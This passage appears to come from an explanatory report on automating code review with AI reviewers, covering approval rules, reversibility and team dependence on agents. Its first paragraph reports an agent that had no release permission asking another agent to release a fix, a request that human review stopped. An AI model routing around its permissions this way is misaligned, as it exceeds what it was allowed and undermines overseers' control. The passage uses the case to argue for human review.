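One argument for keeping people involved is that they can check whether a change was authorized. Clinton describes a Claude agent that investigated incidents at Anthropic but had no permission to release code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent and asked it to release a fix. Human review stopped the request. An AI reviewer that checked only for bugs might have approved the fix, because the code could have been correct even though the first agent had no authority to order its release.

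GitHub can count an AI reviewer's approval toward the number a pull request needs, so a team can accidentally let code merge without human approval. To prevent this, Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends requiring approval from the code's owners. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository. If several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest.

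The two sides also disagree about what review is for. If it is for finding faults, a company can test whether other checks find as many. That test wouldn't satisfy someone who believes a person must answer for every change, and it wouldn't show how much people need to understand. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the Claude Code team fully understands the code. That may be acceptable while agents can explain and repair it, but it makes the team dependent on them during an outage.

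How much review a team can safely automate also depends on how easily it can undo a mistake. Anthropic can quickly switch off a faulty feature with a flag, but a flag can't restore data that a migration has deleted. At the online shop, an AI reviewer alone could reasonably approve the 16-file formatting change, but a person should read the few lines that convert every stored price from pounds to pence.
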